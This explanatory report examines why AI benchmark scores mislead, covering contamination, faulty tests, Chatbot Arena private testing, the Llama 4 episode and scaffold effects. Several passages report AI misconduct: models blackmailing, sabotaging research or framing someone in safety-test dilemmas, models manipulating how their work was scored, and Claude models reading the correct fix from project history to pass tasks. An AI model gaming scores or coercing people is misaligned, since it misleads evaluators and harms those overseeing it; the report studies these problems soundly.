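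The 2022 set-up also left out a source of error that real developers face, the gap between what people choose and what they want. However, developers usually optimise less heavily against a benchmark than against a reward model, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model constantly, whereas a developer may run a benchmark on only a few dozen versions of a model. The curves are a warning about what sustained optimisation can do, but the formulas can't predict where a benchmark score will stop being informative.

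### Fresh copies of old tests

By 2019, image recognition researchers had been competing on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in many more. Because everyone could check each new idea against the same test images, many people expected the published scores to be considerably inflated.

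*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, drawn from the same sources and labelled under the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

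Chance could account for only about one point of this drop. For the rest, either the models had adapted to the old test images or the new images were harder. The latest models lost the least, although they came after the most tuning and would be expected to lose the most if adaptation were the cause. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, so the newer model's lead grew from 9.9 points to 18. Across all the models, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

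Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptation was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy and that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. This doesn't rule out a little adaptation, because a harder test can also spread strong models' scores further apart, which could hide the effect.

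Later researchers traced most of the ImageNet drop to the team's method of matching old and new images for difficulty, which relied on how often labellers accepted an image as a good example of its category. Because only a handful of labellers saw each image, some unclear pictures got high acceptance rates by luck and entered the new test. This is another case of the regressional effect, here in the construction of a test. Correcting for it cut the estimated drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

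Language models made the question urgent again, because they train on text from the web, where test questions circulate. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, using GSM1k, a new set of human-written problems similar in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well as on GSM8K. The lack of adaptation found in image recognition therefore did not hold for every language model.

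A fresh copy of a benchmark can reveal that a model has learned particular questions, but not that it has practised that type of question heavily, because the new questions are of the same type.

### Practice at the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined the effects of what they call training on the test task. A developer may add exam-style questions and answers to the training data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Neither method requires training on the test's own questions, and they regard the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

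The experiment used 56 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention these practices. They then compared the groups' scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

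Next, the researchers trained every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections. The older models, some of which had scored no better than random guessing, improved far more than the newer ones. Afterwards, the newer models' lead on both benchmarks was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

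The newer models might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also tried to reproduce their lead by briefly training copies of older models on the practice questions. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the copies and the originals were both trained further, the difference disappeared.

Another test separated knowledge from skill at multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers normally don't show the model a list of options. They check which option the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but when the researchers rewrote the items as multiple-choice questions, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. When the list of options was removed from MMLU, the newer models' lead there shrank and was no longer significant.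 If these models had memorised the MMLU answers, changing the format of other benchmarks would probably not have produced the same lead. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they had more knowledge.

MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, so much of the newer models' advantage on it was score inflation. GSM8K is less clear, because a model trained on 600,000 maths problems may learn some mathematics as well as the style of the questions, and the experiment can't separate the two. A customer who plans to use a model without further training will also care about the skills it already has, however it acquired them. The comparison held training compute equal, so it doesn't imply that the field had stopped improving. Larger training runs still produced better models, but the apparent gain from each unit of compute shrank to about a sixth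 of its original size by the researchers' measure.

The results also matter for trigger thresholds. Every model in Pythia, an older family, scored no better than chance on MMLU before practice, but followed the same trend as newer families after it. Across the older models, 64,000 practice examples lowered the training compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above chance from about 10²² operations to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenfold reduction. A model that scores at chance may therefore need only a little practice to do better, which an evaluator who treated the score as proof of inability would miss.

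To give models equal practice, an evaluator must be able to train each one and have enough suitable examples. Even then, a developer with better private data may keep an advantage that public data can't remove. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly addresses these problems with a method of preparing models that needs no separate training set. In its main comparison, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, were very different before this preparation and much more similar after it.

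### Training a model to pass a safety test

Anthropic has tried to improve a model's results on a safety test by training it on similar situations. The test consists of invented dilemmas, such as one in which the model could use its knowledge of an affair to blackmail the person about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train models out of such behaviour. Its main measure was the average rate of misconduct across three dilemmas, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22% before this training.

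They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then trained it on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

Direct training on test-like cases improved the test result but did not reduce the many kinds of misbehaviour covered by Anthropic's automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

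In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asked for advice about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer consistent with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Training on this dataset also reduced misconduct on the three dilemmas to about 1%, using 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. It gave the best overall result on the audit.

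Changing the subject matter was not enough to produce this result. During data preparation, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out that step, misconduct rose to 19%, close to its starting level. They think much of the reduction came from the explanations of why some actions are better than others.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in experimental models that had otherwise received only a short course of general chat training, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

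Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the dilemmas that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

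Even the controlled comparison has weaknesses. The team tried many datasets and judged them by their results on the three dilemmas, so the best dataset's 1% may partly reflect selection. The audit is better evidence of whether the improvement was real, but the comparison used an older version of it, and the same company designed the training, the test and the audit. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they have no systematic evidence about larger models. Still, two kinds of training produced the same test score but different results elsewhere, so a regulator who saw only the score could not have told them apart.

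### High scores without doing the tasks

An agent with no relevant ability can get a high score if the test is badly built. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a program designed to exploit the tests scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them without solving a single task on any of the eight. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

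The audit shows that such scores are possible, but not that any developer's published score came about this way. However, Buntz also describes 2025 findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models of the time sometimes manipulated the scoring of their work without being designed to do so. On certain tasks where a model could see how the scoring worked, it manipulated the scoring in every attempt.

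New questions would not help here, because the program never used the questions. Benchmark makers could instead run such a program before publishing and hold back any test on which it scores much above zero.

### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, worked on both the test-task experiments and the leaderboard rule of Blum and Hardt. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms, including Goodhart's, but argues that benchmarks drove so much progress because they rank models reliably, even when the scores mean little outside the test.

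The image-recognition results support him. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, ImageNet scores fell by more than 11 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but drastically different in other respects. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

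However, *ImageNot* compared designs that all had the same training data, whereas developers of language models choose their own data and often keep it secret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that language model rankings partly reflected how much each model had already trained for the benchmark's task. When they gave their 56 models the same task-specific training, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, with maximum moves of 21 and 16 places.

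Hardt agrees, and compares the problem to choosing between a better student and one who crammed for the exam. His remedy is to give every model the same training before the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found that benchmarks with contradictory model rankings mostly agreed after this training. Within a single family of models, the rankings went from strong disagreement to near-perfect agreement. Across all the models, a single underlying factor then accounted for 85% of the variation in scores.

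That agreement is impressive, but the resulting ranking reflects how good the models could become with further training, and a customer may want to know how good they are now. Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't establish construct validity, since they could all be ranking models by the same general ability.

Rankings also depend on how the leaderboard combines tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three tasks, B wins the third, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then enter, finishing behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average worsens to 2, B's stays at 1.67, and B takes first place although neither model has changed. Hardt warns of this effect in his essay and concludes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks.

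The reward-model experiments show a more serious limit. Beyond the peak, a more heavily optimised model gets a higher proxy score than a less optimised one but a lower gold score. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best of 60,000 answers has a higher proxy score than the best of 43, but its gold score has risen by only 0.16, compared with 0.83 for the best of 43. Rankings can survive when every competitor has adapted to the test to a similar degree, but they fail when one has adapted much more than the rest, and leaderboards reward developers for doing so. The Berkeley program had none of the ability being ranked, yet it would have come first or close to it on most of the eight benchmarks.

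Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough to release or dangerous enough to need safeguards. A regulator could still use rankings to set a threshold by naming a reference model instead of a score. A rule requiring 75% accuracy on ImageNet would have passed many models on the original test but none on the new one, where the best score was 72.2%. A rule requiring a model to match ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the original test and 67.0% on the new one, would have passed nearly the same models on both. The regulator would still need other evidence that the reference model was good enough, and would need to check that later models had not matched it simply because they had more training for the test.

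## The record of public capability benchmarks

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the usual measure of how well AI models could repair software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, withdrew its support in February 2026, and published its reasons both times. Few public benchmarks have such a well-documented decline, although the documents come from OpenAI, which was competing for high scores.

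### SWE-bench Verified

Each task starts from a real problem that someone reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that the project's maintainers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others already pass, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

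The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks. Project maintainers had written its tests to check particular fixes, so the tests sometimes required details that nobody could learn from the issue report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a test required a warning in the exact words the maintainers had chosen in a later discussion. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three checking each one. It dropped the 68.3% in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, and built the new benchmark from 500 of the rest.

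GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so faulty tests had probably caused the original benchmark to understate the model's ability. This mattered for safety because OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached a given level of risk. OpenAI also warned at launch that the tasks were probably already in the training data of models trained on internet text.

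The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI audited 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

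The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. The faults had been there since 2024, but they mattered more as models improved. When GPT-4o was failing two-thirds of the benchmark, the 82 tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. For a model that scores 80.9%, they could account for up to 86%, so its failures may have mostly reflected the quality of the tests rather than the model's limits.

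GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software involved, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise, but earlier models may have solved some of them too. The `edit_only` case is also ambiguous, because a human Django expert might remember the parameter from the release notes without having seen the benchmark.

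OpenAI found clearer evidence of contamination by using GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Gemini could produce the fix, including the correct line numbers, from a task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints.

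OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid the problems of its predecessor. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three groups (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences require people who build on the code to share their own, which the researchers hoped would deter companies from training on that code. Another 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups. Scale kept the remaining 858 secret to check later whether models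 had adapted to the public ones.

Each task also came with a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names the tests required. In one comparison, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with this information and 8.4% without it. Some of the difference arises because the information makes the tasks easier, but Deng and colleagues attribute the lower score largely to tests that reject valid solutions.

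Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 23.3% figure matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2. The best model in their paper's main results scored 43.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% in those results and 17.6% under the $2 limit. If 43.6% is the fairer starting point, the rise was about 37 points rather than 57.

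Developers soon began to qualify their own results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, found that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it published scores for SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version with a similar footnote.

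A different weakness emerged in May, when the data company Datacurve launched a rival test called DeepSWE. SWE-Bench Pro had given each model files containing the project's full history, which included the correct fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found Claude models had passed some tasks by reading that fix. This raises the score in the same way as contamination, but is distinct from it because the model may never have seen the answer in training.

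Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI products, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The ranking of the leading products therefore depended on the choice of test. This fits the earlier finding that rankings become unreliable when some competitors have adapted to a test more than others, but the two tests may also have measured different skills.

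OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, classed 200 of them (27.4% of the public set) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation five months after making it, this time without naming a replacement.

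Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. But the audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%.

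OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result of its audit, because GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Artificial Analysis's version of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. Datacurve also had an interest, because it was selling an alternative. Outsiders can't fully check the audit because OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks, which Ganhotra notes in arguing for published audit trails.

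Developers still report results on SWE-Bench Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes a result from a modified set-up that prevents the model from finding answers in the project history. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE after four months. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a solution that a model looked up now scores zero in the index.

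### Memory, faulty tests and real improvement

A test that rejects correct solutions lowers scores, while contamination raises them. The two errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

Unfair tests can also reverse a ranking when one model has been exposed to the answers. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks have unfair tests. Model A solves 90% of the 420 fair tasks and none of the unfair ones, for a score of 75.6%. Model B solves only 85% of the fair tasks but also passes 31 of the unfair ones because it was exposed to their answers, so it ranks higher, at 77.6%, despite being worse at programming.

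Audits work well for finding unfair tests because an engineer can compare a task's description with its test without knowing anything about the model. But their findings depend on which tasks they examine. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that o3 kept failing. Choosing tasks this way helps find tests that reject correct work, but it is poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect work. The true number of faulty tasks in the benchmark may therefore be well above the 82 the audit found.

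Evidence of memorisation is harder to interpret. A model that recites a fix word for word has almost certainly seen it, but might have solved the problem without it. A model can also learn something useful from a fix without being able to recite it. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. Memorisation may have helped them, or well-known problems may be both easier and more widely copied.

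The SWE-Bench Pro figures give a rough minimum for the part of a score that the tests should not have awarded. If 27.4% of the public tasks were broken, 72.6% were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. The engineers' count raises this minimum to 14.4%. Tests that checked too little can explain at most 4.1 points of the first figure and 9.4 of the second, assuming the reviewers recorded every task in which this was the main fault. The remaining 4 or 5 points, approximately, must have another explanation. The models may have remembered the fix, read it in the project history or guessed an unstated requirement, or the reviewers may have been too harsh.

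The audits don't measure real improvement directly. Estimating it would require subtracting the other causes of rising scores, and nobody knows their size well enough to do that. Some improvement is very likely. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose steeply for much of the time that SWE-bench Verified seemed to stall, which suggests that the stall was caused more by the tests than by the models. But the rise on SWE-Bench Pro was also inflated, so it can't show how fast the models were improving.

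### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was supposed to avoid the weaknesses of a fixed set of questions. Visitors to the site enter any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. It gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that the model beats model *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

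*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes in head-to-head contests. The study covered 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Some developers could test several versions of a model under false names, see the scores and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The counts of disguised models are approximate because the researchers identified their owners mainly by asking the models who had made them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

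The gain from choosing the best of several versions depends on how much their scores vary. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. The operators, then called LMArena, objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

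LMArena has the stronger argument about the simulation, but its own estimate covers only luck in the votes. If the versions really differ, the developer can also pick the one whose style the site's visitors like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena doesn't regard this as a distortion. According to The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helped developers to satisfy millions of people's preferences. Choosing a version this way is real improvement if the score is used to show which chatbot visitors enjoy most, but it may be score inflation if the score is treated as a measure of general ability.

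Singh and colleagues also tried the practice. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the published margins of error. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

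The researchers complained that large companies received far more data on what visitors asked. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9% and that the researchers had left many of them out. The researchers gave a separate figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models, and adding it brings their total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

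Arena data is useful to developers because many requests recur. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. Another AI model then judged each copy's answers against those of one of Meta's smaller models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena requests. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test did not improve. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the Arena's leaderboard. The experiment still shows that training on Arena data can produce a large but narrow improvement.

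### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, as the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted. The version that people could download was different. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, in which the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

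Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the ordinary version of Maverick then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. Meta said that it routinely experimented with different versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled the one it submitted as experimental. But according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

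The high score belonged to an experimental version of the model that customers could not get. This went beyond overfitting, in which a product does better on a test than in use. Only a test of the released model could have exposed the substitution. Fresh questions would not have done so, since the experimental version really did please the people who voted for it.

### What the leaderboard changed

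Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish the score of every version tested, limit the number of private versions, choose models for contests more fairly, remove old models evenhandedly and list the ones it removes.

The site adopted the last of these and part of the third. Under its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), it publicly lists retired models and treats the score of a model first tested in secret as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. High-scoring models still had a better chance of being chosen for matchups under that policy. By April 2026, the site had shortened its name to Arena and made the chances "typically uniform", with exceptions, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

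The 2026 policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score for a model offered on the site before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released one. Arena now also publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, alongside its rank.

Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts neither of the two strictest proposals. It still lets developers test multiple versions before release, limited only by the site's capacity, and does not require every score to be published. Waiting for new votes corrects for lucky scores, but developers can still choose the version that voters like best.

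### Cause without a comparison group

To show that pressure on a benchmark made its scores less meaningful, a researcher would want to compare developers who competed for a high score with similar developers who did not. These benchmarks have no such comparison group, because every leading developer knew which scores customers were watching. Training data, models and test settings also all changed together.

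Some of the damage clearly did not come from optimisation pressure. SWE-bench Verified already contained unfair tests when it was released, before anyone had tried to beat it. Contamination can also happen unintentionally, because a company that trains on public code for its general value will pick up the answers too. The Llama 4 episode is the best evidence here of deliberate optimisation, since LMArena could compare two versions of one model on the same site and one of Meta's senior scientists described what the team had done.

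Scale AI's 858 secret tasks for SWE-Bench Pro could help show how much of the rise in scores was specific to the public tasks. Comparing the two sets would miss any weakness they share, such as a copy of the answer in the project history. It also could not show whether a developer had trained to beat the benchmark, because training on public code in good faith could produce the same gap in scores.

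## Changes in test methods that alter what a score says

A benchmark score can move by more than ten points while the model and the tasks stay the same. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's chart of the two models under three scaffolds, in which scores range from about 55% to 72%. With nearly 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

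Smaller differences in scores may be due to chance. Epoch also varied the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss model ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions. Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when it repeated the test with identical settings, though The Decoder presents the range as an effect of the configuration. If a rule required 77%, the same model could fail one run and pass the next.

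Scaffolds matter more on coding tasks because the model has to find files, run programs and recover from its own mistakes, and the scaffold determines which tools it can use. Epoch suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Both approaches are legitimate, but they give different scores for the same model. A leaderboard needs the standard scaffold, while a trigger threshold for a dangerous ability needs the stronger one because people who want to misuse a model will choose good tools.

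Testers also improve their methods over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so part of any difference between its results from before and after that date may come from the scaffold. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has confirmed will work on its systems, while OpenAI ran 477 when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

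Epoch found that scores varied most among the companies that host open-weight models. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through the best of 15 hosts and below 40% through the worst. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally clears up such errors before publishing a score. These faults affected newer models more, and hosts tend to fix them over time. An independent test in the week of a model's launch may therefore give a lower score than the same test a few months later.

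Developers' own tables contain similar discrepancies. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the results that four companies published with their new models within a week. On AutomationBench, a test of agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 came first in both tables, but both models would have exceeded a 40% threshold under Meta's conditions and neither would have under Anthropic's. Marie thinks the companies probably differed in the benchmark version, scaffold, budget or scoring they used.

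Matching scores in different tables can also be misleading. Anthropic and Google both published 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta published 68.3%. Google had copied its figure from Anthropic's announcement, so both 75.4% scores came from a single measurement.

### More computation for each answer

Letting a model reason for longer, take more steps with its tools or make more attempts uses more test-time compute and can raise its score without any change to the model. The benefit of extra attempts depends on how the model's failures are distributed across the tasks.

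METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate was 50%. Ten attempts at each task would then solve about 67% of the tasks, because repetition doesn't help with tasks the model can never do. If every attempt were a coin toss, ten attempts would solve 99.9%.

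But METR makes only six attempts at each task, and six failures are weak evidence that a model can't do it. A model with a 5% chance of success will fail six times in a row about 74% of the time. If GPT-5 had a 5% chance on each of the tasks it always failed, it would solve about 40% of those tasks and 80% of the whole set with ten attempts at each.

This is especially important in computer security, where an attacker can usually try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs simulated attacks on networks and industrial control systems. The Decoder reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved one of these simulations, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had solved it before. If the model's true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of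 failing, but the chance of all ten failing would have been about 3%. A company that wants an agent to run its cooling system, however, would need a success rate much higher than 30%.

AISI also estimates the length of security task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable. In February 2026 it estimated that the task length models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded that trend. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a length, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

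These models therefore have one result at 2.5 million tokens and another, too high for the test to measure, at a larger budget. If a government had earlier based a trigger threshold on AISI's published trend, the threshold would literally refer to the result under the token limit. The result at the larger budget would probably fit the threshold's purpose better, because the government would have wanted to know what attackers could do, and attackers don't have to observe AISI's limit. The two readings now give different answers, though they may have given much the same answer when the threshold was written, if models then gained little from extra tokens.

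Ordinary coding scores have the same problem. In the SWE-Bench Pro results described earlier, a tight limit on steps and spending cut Claude Sonnet 4's score by more than half, so a target on such a test means little unless it includes those limits.

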